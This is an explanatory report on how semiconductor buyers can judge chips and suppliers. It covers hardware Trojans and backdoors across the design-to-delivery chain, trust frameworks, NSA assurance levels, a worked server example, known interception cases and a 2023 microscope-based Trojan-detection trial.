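# How buyers of semiconductors can establish trust in chips, their suppliers and the countries that make them

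## What a chip buyer needs to know and the three ways to find out

A semiconductor chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries electronic circuits. The largest chips have billions of transistors. Chips run phones, cars, power grids, weapons and data centres. Few companies now make a chip from start to finish. Typically, one company designs the chip, partly from circuit blocks it licenses from others. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, then manufactures it. Other companies package, test, program and sell it. A chip's components can travel more than 25,000 miles and cross more than 70 borders in the process, according to ORF America's *Building Resilient Supply Chains*.

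Many of the companies along that route could alter, copy or replace the chip, and the buyer receives a sealed package with a part number on it. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that even for routine microcontrollers, the small processors inside appliances and vehicles, it is difficult to produce strong evidence that a particular unit is authentic and unmodified before it goes into a product. *Trojan-Free FPGA Hardware?* (Waltoft-Olsen, Øverlier and Dyrkolbotn, 2025) reviewed the published methods for finding malicious circuits in field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose logic the customer configures after purchase. It judged the methods infeasible for end users, because they require things like laser microscopes, a trusted reference or a say in the original design, and concluded that these buyers have to rely on the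 vendor.

Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues acknowledge that a few buyers have the leverage and resources to oversee design and manufacture. Smaller buyers can still ask what others have checked. Knowing who handles a chip during design and production helps them decide what to ask for.

### The making of a chip, and who could tamper with it

Much of the research on tampering concerns hardware Trojans. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's federal agency for cybersecurity innovation, defines a hardware Trojan as a malicious, intentional and stealthy modification of an integrated circuit. The same change made by accident would be an ordinary fault. A Trojan has a payload, which is the harm it does, such as leaking a key or halting the processor. It usually also has a trigger, an event that activates the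 payload, such as a rare input, a counter reaching a set value or a radio signal. Until the trigger occurs, the chip behaves normally and passes its tests.

A backdoor is a hidden means of access or control in hardware, software or firmware (the low-level software stored in a device). *ROSA* (2025), which is about finding backdoors in programs, gives the example of login credentials written into a web server's code, which let in anyone who knows them. A backdoor can be accidental, as when a developer forgets to remove an access route used for debugging. A Trojan can open a backdoor, but a backdoor can also be part of the product's original design, in which case comparing the chip with its design would not reveal it.

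Chip design starts with a specification of what the chip should do. Engineers then write the design in a hardware description language, which looks like a programming language. They usually write at register-transfer level (RTL), describing how data move between storage elements at each tick of the clock. Part of the design is third-party IP, meaning circuit blocks licensed from another company. A dishonest licensor can hide a Trojan in such a block. Sisejkovic and colleagues rate this threat as low while the design stays with a trusted owner, because the Trojan sits only in the licensed files and has no direct access to the rest of the design.

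Electronic design automation (EDA) tools, typically from Synopsys or Cadence, then translate the RTL description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a library of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that must match the foundry's process. Further EDA tools place the gates and route the wires to produce the layout, the file of geometric shapes that goes to the foundry. A corrupted tool would have access to the complete design, and researchers have already used standard EDA tools to insert Trojans automatically. An attacker could also start by compromising the tools' suppliers. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (2026) analyses this route.

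Some chip companies hand the RTL or the netlist to an external design house, which produces the layout and usually adds test circuitry. This includes scan chains, extra wiring that lets engineers read the chip's internal state. Because the test interface could leak sensitive data, manufacturers often encrypt or destroy it before the chip goes on sale. An interface that someone left working by mistake would be a forgotten backdoor.

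The foundry, or a mask house working for it, turns the layout into masks, the plates used to transfer each layer's pattern onto the silicon wafer. A compromised foundry, a rogue process engineer or someone who intercepts the layout file in transit could insert, swap or alter logic cells, and *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) describes such changes as difficult to discover after fabrication. An engineer can also change the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts, without altering the shapes in the layout. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) also identifies the foundry as the place to worry about cloning and overproduction, because it has everything it needs to make extra chips and sell them.

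Chips then go to testing and packaging. Compromised test equipment could conceal a Trojan, and if testing fails, bad chips reach the market. For that reason, *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats testing as a critical stage, although nobody inserts a Trojan there. The circuit is fixed in silicon by this point, but an assembly plant can still add a hostile component or a small antenna inside the package.

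Provisioning, which follows testing, loads data into the chip, including its cryptographic keys. Theft at this stage leaves no trace in the silicon, and anyone with a copy of a device's secret key may be able to impersonate the device or read what the key protects. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* identifies programming, repair and refurbishment as the most plausible points for firmware tampering, because people legitimately reprogram chips then and an unauthorised change is hard to distinguish from an authorised one. Finally, distributors and equipment makers can replace genuine parts with counterfeit or infected ones. Rekhi and colleagues note that old, discarded chips also often end up in new hardware, which reduces quality and performance.

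### Which stages carry the most risk

Sisejkovic and colleagues roughly quantify the opportunities for inserting a Trojan, defining the attacker's effort as E = κ/τ and the potential impact as I = τ × δ. The value of κ depends on how much reverse engineering the attacker needs to understand the design: 1 for RTL, 2 for a netlist, 3 for a layout, 4 for a chip and 5 for a finished device. The value of τ is 1 in a trusted environment and 2 in an untrusted one, where the attacker can work unobserved. The value of δ is 2 if the attacker has direct access to the design and 1 otherwise.

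| Who makes the change, and where | Effort (E) | Impact (I) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensor of a block, in the owner's RTL | 1 | 1 |
| Owner's own employee, in the RTL | 1 | 2 |
| Employee of an external design house, in the RTL | 0.5 | 4 |
| Employee of an external design house, in the netlist | 1 | 4 |
| Foundry employee, in the layout | 1.5 | 4 |
| Foundry employee, in the dopants | 2 | 4 |
| Assembly plant employee, in the package | 2 | 2 |
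| Equipment maker's employee, swapping devices | 2.5 | 2 |

An outside design house working on the RTL scores worst, because an attack there takes the least effort and has the greatest impact. These scores are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. The researchers assume, for example, that an insider at the chip's owner can do only half the damage of an insider at a contractor.

Rekhi and colleagues also rank the designer first, using a different method. They start with a conspiracy of everyone who could help insert a Trojan, give it a severity of 10 and remove one member at a time. Severity drops to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer, though the scale shows only order, so the size of the gap isn't meaningful. They reason that a designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that testers are very unlikely to hit, while a manufacturer has to add circuitry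 to the layout, which makes the Trojan easier to find. This probably understates what a foundry can do, since it can change the dopants or an existing cell without adding circuitry. Still, a buyer who asks only which country the foundry is in will miss the design stage, which both studies rank first.

Attackers at several stages can also cooperate. Sisejkovic and colleagues describe a scenario in which an employee of the chip's owner reveals that a processor will control an aircraft. The design house then builds in a Trojan that stops the processor when a radio signal arrives, the assembly plant mounts an antenna in the package, and an employee of the aircraft company installs the chip in the chosen plane. This takes a great deal of planning, but no single participant has to do all the work.

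Nobody knows how often any of this happens. In January 2023 Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no confirmed hardware Trojan in the real world. The best-known suspicion, that one disabled a Syrian radar before an air strike, is speculation. The absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety, because a company that found a Trojan would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. But as Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues observe, it does make the expense of looking for Trojans hard to justify, especially since inserting one takes a highly skilled and well-equipped attacker. In *Bases for Trust in a Supply Chain*, Schneider and Sherman (2021) explain why an attacker might still bother. One alteration reaches every new unit of the product, a well-concealed one stays available until the attacker wants it, and altering the product may be the only way into systems that nobody can get at after deployment.

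### What "trustworthy" means

In autumn 2019 Intel asked the Lawfare Institute, which publishes on law and national security, to convene experts on how to judge whether hardware and software deserve trust. The working group published its report, *Creating a Framework for Supply Chain Trust in Hardware and Software*, in May 2022. Rosenzweig and Wittes (2022), the group's chair and chief rapporteur, summarised it the same day in *How Can One Know When To Trust Hardware and Software?* They write that the group defines a trustworthy artifact as one "that does what is expected of it and nothing more".

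The second half of that definition is much harder to check than the first. A buyer can run a chip to check that it does what its data sheet promises, but "nothing more" covers everything the chip might ever do, on any input and at any time. A Trojan or a backdoor violates only the second half.

Security is narrower than trustworthiness. NIST defines trustworthiness relative to the critical requirements a system has to meet, and includes privacy, reliability, resilience and safety as well as security. A chip that failed in the cold would not be trustworthy for a car maker, even if no attacker could penetrate it.

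Reliable supply is a separate concern, because chips that arrive on time can still contain a Trojan, and sound chips can be impossible to get during a shortage. Governments tend to combine these concerns. *Trusted Chips*, a paper by Andreas Schumacher for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists export control, protection of sensitive information, avoiding overreliance on suppliers outside market rules, and a commercially viable supply among the goals that officials have grouped under the phrase "trusted chips". Schumacher thinks one label cannot serve all these goals and that governments should agree on specific objectives instead of a definition. His objection is valid for policy that uses the phrase loosely, but a buyer with one product to build can avoid the problem by writing down what the chip must and must not do.

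### Three questions about any chip

The working group divided the inquiry into three questions. The first, on technical capacity, is whether the manufacturer and its suppliers built their products competently and transparently, so that they withstand attack from inside and outside. The second, on corporate intent, is whether the manufacturer has kept privileged access for itself or someone else without the user's knowledge. The third, on law and policy, is what protects the product from improper intervention and who decides whether an intervention is proper. Lawfare's *Trusted Hardware and Software*, an earlier bibliography by the group, put the third question more bluntly, asking what protections exist against intervention by states.

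Each question needs a different kind of evidence. Technical assurance is evidence from the chip or its design, obtained through inspection, testing or proof. A supplier audit is an independent examination of a company's ownership, management, sites, records and engineering practice. An assessment of the legal environment covers the laws, courts and government powers that can compel, restrain or protect the supplier.

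A network chip may accept firmware updates signed with the manufacturer's key. Tests may show that the chip works and rejects updates without a valid signature, but not whether the manufacturer would misuse its key. That depends on who owns and runs the company and how it guards the key. Even an honest and careful company might receive a secret government order to sign a malicious update, and whether it could refuse or appeal to a court depends on the law.

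Intel paid for the working group. Rosenzweig and Wittes report that neither Intel nor any other outside body had editorial control or oversight. The funding is still relevant because a chipmaker has an interest in the standards by which buyers judge chipmakers, and the group itself warns in its principles about conflicts of interest in evaluation. However, the group's three questions do not obviously favour Intel, and a buyer can use them without having to trust the group.

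### Grounds for trust

Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell, and Sherman are both members of the working group and wrote their paper as part of the same Intel-supported project. They sort reasons for trusting a system by where the reasons come from.

A buyer who trusts a system on axiomatic grounds accepts a belief about how it behaves without any evidence from the system itself. Buyers do this when they trust a chip because its foundry is in an allied country, because the manufacturer holds an ISO quality certificate, or because the manufacturer would face prosecution or ruin if it cheated. Schneider and Sherman classify as axiomatic many of the criteria that a CSIS working group drew up in 2020 for suppliers of 5G networks. They object that facts about the people who made a chip do not establish what is in it.

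Analytic grounds for trust come from examining the chip itself. An engineer can run it on selected inputs and generalise from the results, or can prove from the design that it satisfies a formal specification. Testing can reveal particular misbehaviour but cannot rule it out, because there are too many inputs to try. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take some 585 years. Real chips also have memory, so their behaviour depends on sequences of inputs, of which there are vastly more. A proof covers every input, but only for the property that someone thought to prove, and today's methods work only on designs of limited size. A proof also needs a description of the chip's internals, which the vendor may withhold. Even a perfect examination of one unit does not show that the units in the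 buyer's equipment are the same.

With a synthesized ground, a buyer trusts the whole because they trust its parts and whatever joins them. An example is split manufacturing, in which independent companies carry out different steps of a chip's fabrication, so an attacker gains less by corrupting one of them.

Schneider and Sherman also show how far back a buyer would have to look. They draw the supply chain as a tree, with the finished product at the base and its components, their components and so on branching away from it. In principle the buyer can start from a cut, a set of components chosen so that every path from the outermost branches to the product passes through at least one of them. The buyer must then establish that each component in the cut deserves trust and that nothing goes wrong between the cut and the finished product. That second condition requires the equivalent of tamper-proof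 packaging whenever chips change hands. In practice the evidence about the components in the cut will be incomplete. Looking further back would improve it, but the buyer often cannot learn a component's full history. Accountability helps because a company that will answer for its product has reason to impose requirements on its own suppliers, including those in countries where the buyer's regulators have no power.

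Tests, inspections and proofs supply analytic evidence. Supplier audits and legal assessments supply mostly axiomatic evidence, since they concern the maker. They still matter because no test of today's chip covers the firmware its manufacturer will send out next year. For that firmware, the buyer can rely only on the company and the law.

The working group's framework has four principles. The first is to maximise transparency, which Rosenzweig and Wittes call the greatest engine of trust, because people can test and verify only what they can see. The second is to hold whoever puts a product on the market accountable for its trustworthiness, and the group regards the lack of any mechanism for this as a warning sign. The third is independent evaluation, since a manufacturer that assesses its own product has a conflict of interest. The fourth is to prefer analytic evidence to axiomatic evidence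 where feasible, though the group concedes that analytic evidence costs significantly more and is harder to obtain. The group's summary also describes analytic criteria as "capable of definitive measurement", a stronger claim than any Schneider and Sherman make for testing. The preference is justified without that claim, because a test result is at least evidence about the chip itself.

The group believed that buyers can compare how trustworthy products are, though no one can settle whether a given product is trustworthy. It also held that how far buyers can reduce the risk often depends strongly on the effort they put in. The comparison will seldom be clear-cut. One chip might have a design open to outside inspection but come from a country with weak courts, while its rival has a closed design and comes from a country with strong ones. Rosenzweig and Wittes offer no formula for such cases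 and expect none. They write that the choice depends on how much risk the buyer will tolerate, what the product is for and where it will operate.

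## Deciding which chips to check, against whom and how thoroughly

Asking suppliers for "trusted chips" doesn't tell them exactly what to prove. According to Schumacher's paper for CSIS, the phrase has two narrow meanings in the industry. It can refer to a microcontroller with built-in cryptographic functions, known as a Trusted Platform Module, or to a supply chain whose members a government has accredited, as in the US Trusted Supplier Program. A supplier could therefore use "trusted" for a cryptographic chip from a factory nobody has vetted, or for a chip with no security functions from an accredited factory.

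Schumacher wants policymakers to answer four questions: which semiconductors they mean, which systems, what they want to achieve and how reliably, and whether the result is commercially viable. A single buyer can ask the same questions.

Only microcontrollers, microprocessors and non-volatile memories (which keep their data without power) can in principle carry security features on the chip. Schumacher puts them at 20 to 30 percent of the semiconductor market. Most other chips, such as sensors and power semiconductors, lack the computing capacity and memory, so most chips could not comply with a rule requiring every chip to prove its identity cryptographically. Giving each chip a tamper-proof identifier would usually cost too much. Printing a unique mark on the package is cheaper, but catching copied marks would require a global database. Simple parts still matter. Privacy International's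 *The hidden threat* warns that cheap chips often get less scrutiny, and cites a flaw in a MediaTek chip that gave access to a device's microphone and camera.

The type of system determines how much of its supply chain a buyer can hope to control. Military communications equipment has few buyers and few accredited suppliers, and the buyers will pay for strict control. Consumers can buy good on-chip security for a phone or laptop as an add-on for under $30, but the supply chains for these devices are hard to control. One large US electronics company lists 200 suppliers with 600 sites, and Schumacher considers end-to-end control of such a chain commercially unviable.

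On reliability, he suggests that a trade remedy might count as a success at 80 percent and export control at 95 percent, while critical defence uses could demand more. Percentages suit goods in bulk but work poorly for tampering, because an attacker who can alter 5 percent of a shipment may also be able to choose where that 5 percent goes. A buyer concerned about tampering does better to specify how capable an attacker the chip must withstand. The goals also differ, which is the best argument against a single label. Export control aims to keep chips away from adversaries, and a certificate that a chip is free of tampering does nothing to stop its resale.

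### How strong an attacker to plan for

*DoD Microelectronics* (2022), published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), gives military programmes a method for making these decisions. The programme first rates the damage that failure or subversion of the whole system would do. At level 1, the country loses some capability but essential operations continue. At level 2, the consequences are grave, but a backup can take over and the failure does not spread across many systems. At level 3, the failure might threaten the government's existence and spread widely. The programme then looks up each critical component according to what its failure would do to the system.

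| Level of the system | Negligible effect | Partial, acceptable | Significant, unacceptable | Total mission failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

A component can keep a lower level only if compromising it would not give an attacker a way into something more critical. NSA gives the example of a part that manages power distribution, which may be simple and handle nothing sensitive, but could be catastrophic if subverted. A networked component must not have a lower level than any other component with which it shares a trusted relationship or an unfiltered connection.

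Each level corresponds to a class of attack. Level 1 covers attacks that let the attacker disable or subvert the system on command, and that need one easy point of access, publicly available technology and at most about six person-years of expert work. NSA defines easy access broadly, to include any internet-connected network, any single American without a security clearance and any foreign-owned company servicing part of the supply chain. Almost every commercial chip passes through at least one of these. Level 2 adds attacks that take up to 50 person-years or a difficult point of access, such as a computer network with no outside connection. Level 3 adds programmes that a state directs as a national priority, and "blind" attacks, whose effects the attacker cannot aim or time. Blind attacks come last because they are less useful to an attacker.

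In August 2026 the NSA issued its first detailed guidance of this kind for application-specific integrated circuits, which are chips designed for a particular task. Its catalogue of threats has 18 categories (Jamison, 2026, *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats*). Rambus, a chip-technology company, points out that the guidance excludes the firmware running on the chip and largely excludes packages that hold several chips. Server buyers have to deal with both the firmware and these packages.

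### A server board, worked by hand

Suppose an electricity company is buying a server for its control room. Losing the server would be grave, but a second control room could take over, so the company treats it as a level 2 system, putting its own losses in place of NSA's national ones. It draws the board's supply chain as a tree, following Schneider and Sherman:

```
Finished server board
├── Processor
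│   ├── Designer's own circuits
│   ├── Third-party IP
│   └── Masks
├── Management controller
│   ├── Controller chip
│   └── Controller firmware
├── Network chip with its firmware
├── Flash chip with the start-up firmware
├── Power controller
├── Temperature sensor
├── Status-light driver
└── Bare board and passive parts
```

This greatly simplifies a real server, which has dozens of components with firmware and hundreds of active components, according to the hardware security trainer Joe FitzPatrick in The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* (2019). The management controller is a small computer that lets administrators restart and repair the server remotely.

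The simplest cut, or set of components to check, is the eight items attached directly to the board. The company could also list the management controller's chip and firmware separately, for a cut of nine. Separating them is useful because the company can check the firmware file, but not the chip, by computing a hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file. But if the company checked the chip and forgot the firmware, the checked components would not form a cut, because malicious firmware could reach the board without passing through any of them.

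The company would like to check the processor's licensed design blocks and masks as well, but it will probably have to stop at the finished chip, because the designer will not open its files to a customer of this size. In practice, how far back a buyer can check depends largely on the access it can get.

Checking the cut does not cover the steps between it and the finished board. The company drew its tree from the parts list, so an extra chip soldered on at the assembly plant would not appear in it. To catch such a chip, somebody must compare finished boards with the approved layout. After that, the board needs tamper-evident packaging and a chain of custody (a record of who held it and when). Firmware updates come through the same branches of the tree as the original parts, so each new version needs checking too.

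The company can now assign levels with NSA's table and its rule on connections.

| Part | If it simply failed | Level from the table | Final level | Reason for any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | Server stops | 2 | 2 | |
| Network chip | Server is cut off | 2 | 2 | |
| Flash chip | Server cannot start | 2 | 2 | |
| Power controller | Server stops | 2 | 2 | |
| Management controller | Staff lose remote repair | 1 | 2 | It can restart the server and rewrite firmware |
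| Temperature sensor | One reading is missing | 1 | 2 | It shares an unfiltered bus with the management controller |
| Status-light driver | A light goes out | 1 | 1 | |

The rule on connections raises almost the whole board to level 2. If the company can put a filter between the sensor and the controller, it has one fewer part to check at that level. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, would reduce the number of trusted parts much further. The Intercept reports his proposal that US government systems should rely only on the central processor for their integrity, and that US companies should make it in the United States, so that an implant elsewhere on the board could not break security. His plan would protect data better than availability, which is the main concern for a control room. The Intercept also quotes a warning in a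 US intelligence wiki that a sabotaged power supply could damage the motherboard or start a fire, which no processor can prevent.

The company's requirement might then include these lines, each of which a delivered board either meets or fails:

- The board carries no active component that is missing from the parts list.
- The start-up and management firmware match the vendor's published hashes.
- The management controller refuses firmware without a valid signature from the vendor.
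- The seals are intact on arrival, and the seller can account for every handover.

None of these would expose a Trojan inside the processor. Whether the company should pay for evidence on that depends partly on how likely such an attack is.

### What is known to have happened

The best-documented hardware attacks took place in transit. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article in NSA's internal newsletter, describes how staff intercept servers and routers on their way to a target, take them to a secret location, install beacons (implants that later contact the agency), repack the devices and send them on. The Intercept, using documents that Edward Snowden leaked, identifies one target as Syria's state telecommunications company. Several months after delivery, a beacon contacted the agency, which found that it could also reach the national mobile network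 and collect subscribers' call records and locations. A slide from NSA (2013) describes another operation, which intercepted equipment for a classified internet-telephone network.

Other countries do this too. According to the same leaked documents, French intelligence supplied computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002 and could read everything on them by 2004. German intelligence had set up front companies by 2005 to gain access to the supply of computer components.

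There is less evidence of compromise at the vendor. A leaked NSA budget text hosted by the digital-rights group EFF (2014) describes a project that spends money on corporate partnerships and on inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and communications devices. Computer Weekly's *New revelations from the Snowden archive surface* reports a claim from Jacob Appelbaum's doctoral thesis that NSA files name Cavium, an American processor maker, as a successfully "SIGINT-enabled" (signals intelligence) supplier. Appelbaum does not suggest that Cavium knew. Marvell, which bought Cavium in 2018, says it builds no backdoors for any government, but did not answer Computer Weekly's specific questions. This case is closer than the interceptions to an alleged compromise of a chip, and it concerns a supplier in the country many Western buyers would trust first. However, the files remain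 unpublished, and the allegation does not establish whether anyone altered silicon.

The most famous reported case of hardware tampering may never have happened. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek, relying on 17 anonymous sources, reported that Chinese military operatives had planted microchips on Supermicro motherboards and gained access to servers at more than 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro flatly denied the story, the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw no reason to doubt the denials, and two of the article's named sources expressed scepticism. Bloomberg stood by its reporting. Weaver dismisses the story but says the attack it described would have worked. The story shouldn't count as evidence that Supermicro's boards were compromised, but it is a fair reason for buyers to compare boards with their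 intended layouts.

Counterfeiters relabel discarded chips as new. They want only the money, so a part has to pass inspection just once. Villasenor (2013) warns in *Compromised By Design* that such parts can fail early, with potentially disastrous results.

For Trojans in deployed chips, Reimann, Sisejkovic and Leupers, in *Integrity at Every Link*, likewise know of no conclusively documented case.

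### How far the record can guide a buyer

If a good Trojan is hard to find, the lack of confirmed Trojans proves little. As a rough calculation, suppose each Trojan in the field has a 1 percent chance of ever becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that the public has heard of none is then about 90 percent with ten Trojans in use (0.99^10), 37 percent with 100 and less than 1 percent with 500. If the chance of discovery is only 0.1 percent, the chance that all 500 stay secret is 61 percent. Nobody knows the true chance of discovery. US intelligence agencies admitted in a secret 2009 report that they lacked the access and technology to detect supply-chain operations reliably, and that victims were unwilling to report them.

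The known cases are also a skewed sample. Most come from a single leak of documents written mainly by American agencies between 2007 and 2013. They prove that interception in transit works and that states use it, but not which country uses it most.

Buyers can take some reassurance from attackers' incentives. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told The Intercept that an attack during design or manufacture is highly risky for the attacker, who has many safer alternatives. FitzPatrick adds that most organisations have plenty of weaknesses that attackers can exploit without a supply-chain attack. The NSA used such attacks for "isolated or complex networks", so a buyer whose systems are hard to reach over the internet has more reason to worry about its hardware than one that attackers can break into with a fraudulent email.

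Villasenor is more pessimistic. He estimates that if one in a thousand of the world's hundreds of thousands of chip designers would consider corrupting a design, there are hundreds of such people with the skills and access. But the one-in-a-thousand rate is an assumption, and considering it is much easier than doing it undetected. His figures do show that the opportunity exists, which is enough to justify checks where a Trojan would be catastrophic. For most other buyers, money is better spent first on detecting counterfeits and securing firmware and transport.

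### Which evidence bears on which adversary

The evidence a buyer needs can depend on the attacker's method as well as the attacker's identity. Reimann and colleagues distinguish Trojans tailored to a particular design from generic ones. A tailored Trojan can have a controllable trigger, but the attacker must understand the design. Anyone with access can insert a generic Trojan at any stage. Hiding the chip's purpose from the foundry makes tailored Trojans harder to insert but does little against generic ones. A state can also attack without altering the silicon, by ordering the supplier to sign a malicious update or by opening the shipment in transit. Interception requires no power over the supplier, so it has its own row in the table.

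| Adversary | Typical attack | Technical assurance | Supplier audit | Legal environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeiter | Sells used or relabelled chips as new | Strong: inspection and electrical tests can reveal wear or the wrong part | Useful: the distributor's purchase records | Minor: helps mainly in recovering losses |
| Insider at the designer or design house | Hides a Trojan with a rare trigger, or steals a signing key | Mixed: design review may find the Trojan, but key theft leaves no trace in the chip | Strong: access controls, independent review of changes, logs | Minor, unless a state can coerce the insider |
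| Compromised foundry | Alters the layout or dopants, or makes extra chips | Useful but costly: comparing the chip with its layout, which can miss dopant changes | Useful: site security, control of masks, wafer counts | Useful: whether a state can direct the foundry |
| State with legal power over the supplier | Orders a backdoor, a malicious update or the surrender of keys | Limited: can find some existing backdoors, but cannot test a future update | Limited: shows who holds the keys and where, but the supplier may have to hide the order | Strong: what the state can compel, and whether a court can stop it |
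| State that intercepts shipments | Adds an implant or changes firmware in transit | Strong for firmware hashes and visible additions, weaker for replaced chips | Useful: seals, routes and custody records | Minor: shows which states could lawfully seize the goods on the route |

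## Checking a manufactured chip against its design

The electricity company's list would not expose a Trojan inside the processor, and factory tests probably wouldn't either. Those tests are designed to find manufacturing faults, and they cover far too few inputs to have much chance of triggering a Trojan. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* still recommends routine functional tests because they are cheap and leave the chip intact, but only as a complement to physical inspection.

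An extra or altered circuit is present in the silicon even if nothing has triggered it, so an inspector can look for it by opening the chip, photographing its circuits with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the layout. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) describe one of the few public end-to-end trials of this method. They assume that the layout is sound and that the danger lies in manufacturing and transport.

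### Opening and photographing the chip

Inspection destroys at least one chip, and usually more. Laboratories often start by cutting one chip through all its layers to learn what each is made of and how thick it is, according to *SoK*, a survey by Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering (recovering a circuit from a finished product). According to *CRESS* (2026), a laboratory with a database of known manufacturing processes can also use these measurements to identify the one used to make the chip. If the seller has named the process, the buyer can check that claim against the result. The laboratory needs more copies because a mistake in the later steps can ruin a chip.

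The next step is to remove the package. Most packages are plastic, and acid dissolves them. Some packages that contain several chips have a metal lid, which a milling machine can remove. None of the papers in the survey describes how to open a ceramic package, although ceramic packages are common in military and space electronics.

The inspector then has to reach the transistors, which lie at the bottom of the chip under a stack of metal wiring. One way is to remove the wiring layer by layer from the top and photograph each layer. This shows the whole circuit, but the surface has to stay flat throughout, and removing too much damages the layer below. Puschner and colleagues worked from the back instead. They milled away most of the silicon underneath the transistors and etched off the rest with choline hydroxide, so they had to prepare and photograph only one surface. In images from the back,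 each standard cell appears as a pattern of bright dots, which are vias, the small metal plugs that connect the transistors to the wiring. This method is quicker, but it does not show the upper wiring, so it could miss a change that reroutes wires and leaves every cell in place.

A scanning electron microscope sweeps a narrow beam of electrons across the surface and builds an image from the electrons that come back. It can capture only a small area at once, so it takes a grid of overlapping pictures. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the 2023 trial used several thousand pictures, and that the microscope ran for 23 to 53 hours per chip.

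Software stitches the pictures into one large image and lines it up with the layout. Images taken from the back of the chip are mirror images of the layout. Small stitching errors had also distorted the large image into a slight trapezoid, so the researchers had to correct for perspective as well as position, scale and rotation.

Once the chip images are aligned with the layout, the layout shows which type of cell should be at each position. Puschner and colleagues searched for added cells and replaced cells. Filler cells, which occupy the gaps between working cells, have no vias, so vias where a filler should be mean that somebody has added a working cell. To find replaced cells, the software used one cell of each type as a template and compared every other cell with the same label against it. Where the images were too similar for this comparison to work, it compared only the pattern of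 vias.

Finally, a person looks at each cell the software flagged and decides whether the difference is real. Many flags come from dirt. On the 28 nm chip, a single hair or speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. Karadağ and colleagues expect this manual work to remain, because they consider fully automatic recognition unrealistic even with better data.

### How many chips to destroy

The buyer never uses the chips that the laboratory opens, so the result has to carry over from the sample to the rest of the delivery. If a fraction p of the chips have been altered and the buyer picks n of them at random, the chance that the sample contains no altered chip is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent confident of including at least one, the buyer needs this chance to be no more than 0.05, which gives

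n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a change present in 1 percent of chips, n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, so the laboratory must destroy 299 chips. If each chip needed 36 hours of microscope time, as the 28 nm chip did in the trial, the sample would occupy one microscope for about 15 months. The formula also assumes that the delivery is much larger than the sample and that the inspector never overlooks a change in an opened chip. If the inspector caught only half of the altered chips, the laboratory would have to destroy 598.

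A change in the masks takes much less work to find because it is in every chip made from them, so inspecting one chip is enough if the inspection is good. This includes changes made by altering the layout file on its way to the foundry, which is among the easier attacks because it requires only access to the file.

Small chips are an exception. Their masks usually carry several copies of the chip side by side, and an attacker at the mask house could alter just one of them. If the mask carried 20 copies, 5 percent of the chips would have the change, and the buyer would need 59 samples. Random sampling is very unlikely to catch someone who swaps a handful of finished chips on the way to one customer. Seals and custody records offer more protection against such swaps.

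### The 2023 trial

Moos had designed four chips during his doctoral research and had a foundry make them, so the group held both the chips and their layouts. Because the group could not put Trojans into finished chips, a "red team" made ten changes to each layout instead, and a "blue team" looked for the differences without knowing what or where they were. This is equivalent for the software, which only has to find mismatches between a chip and its layout. Each chip came from a different generation of manufacturing process. The industry names these generations in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process with smaller, denser circuits.

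| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area inspected (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Cells, apparently including fillers | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False flags | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

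The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Puschner and colleagues consider this grounds for optimism, which is justified for older processes. But the sample is small. Finding all 30 changes on the three older chips is compatible with a true miss rate of almost 10 percent, since a team with a miss rate of 9.5 percent would still find all 30 about 5 percent of the time (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05). The red team also placed its changes at random positions, whereas a real attacker would look for positions where changes are hardest to see.

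The number of false flags determines how much work is left for human reviewers. Ruhr University Bochum reports about 500 among more than 1.5 million standard cells, or about one per 3,000. At that rate, a chip with 100 million cells would produce about 33,000 false flags. Checking each for one minute would take a reviewer about 14 working weeks, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the one real change among thousands of specks and smudges.

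The 33,000 figure is very uncertain. If filler cells are counted, the rate on the 65 nm chip would give about 1,000 flags per 100 million cells, and the rate on the 90 nm chip about 30,000. The 90 nm chip did much worse despite its larger features, so smaller features can't be the whole explanation. Dust or debris affected 161 cells across the four chips. The researchers had neither a clean room nor a microscope made for photographing chips, and they expect both would help.

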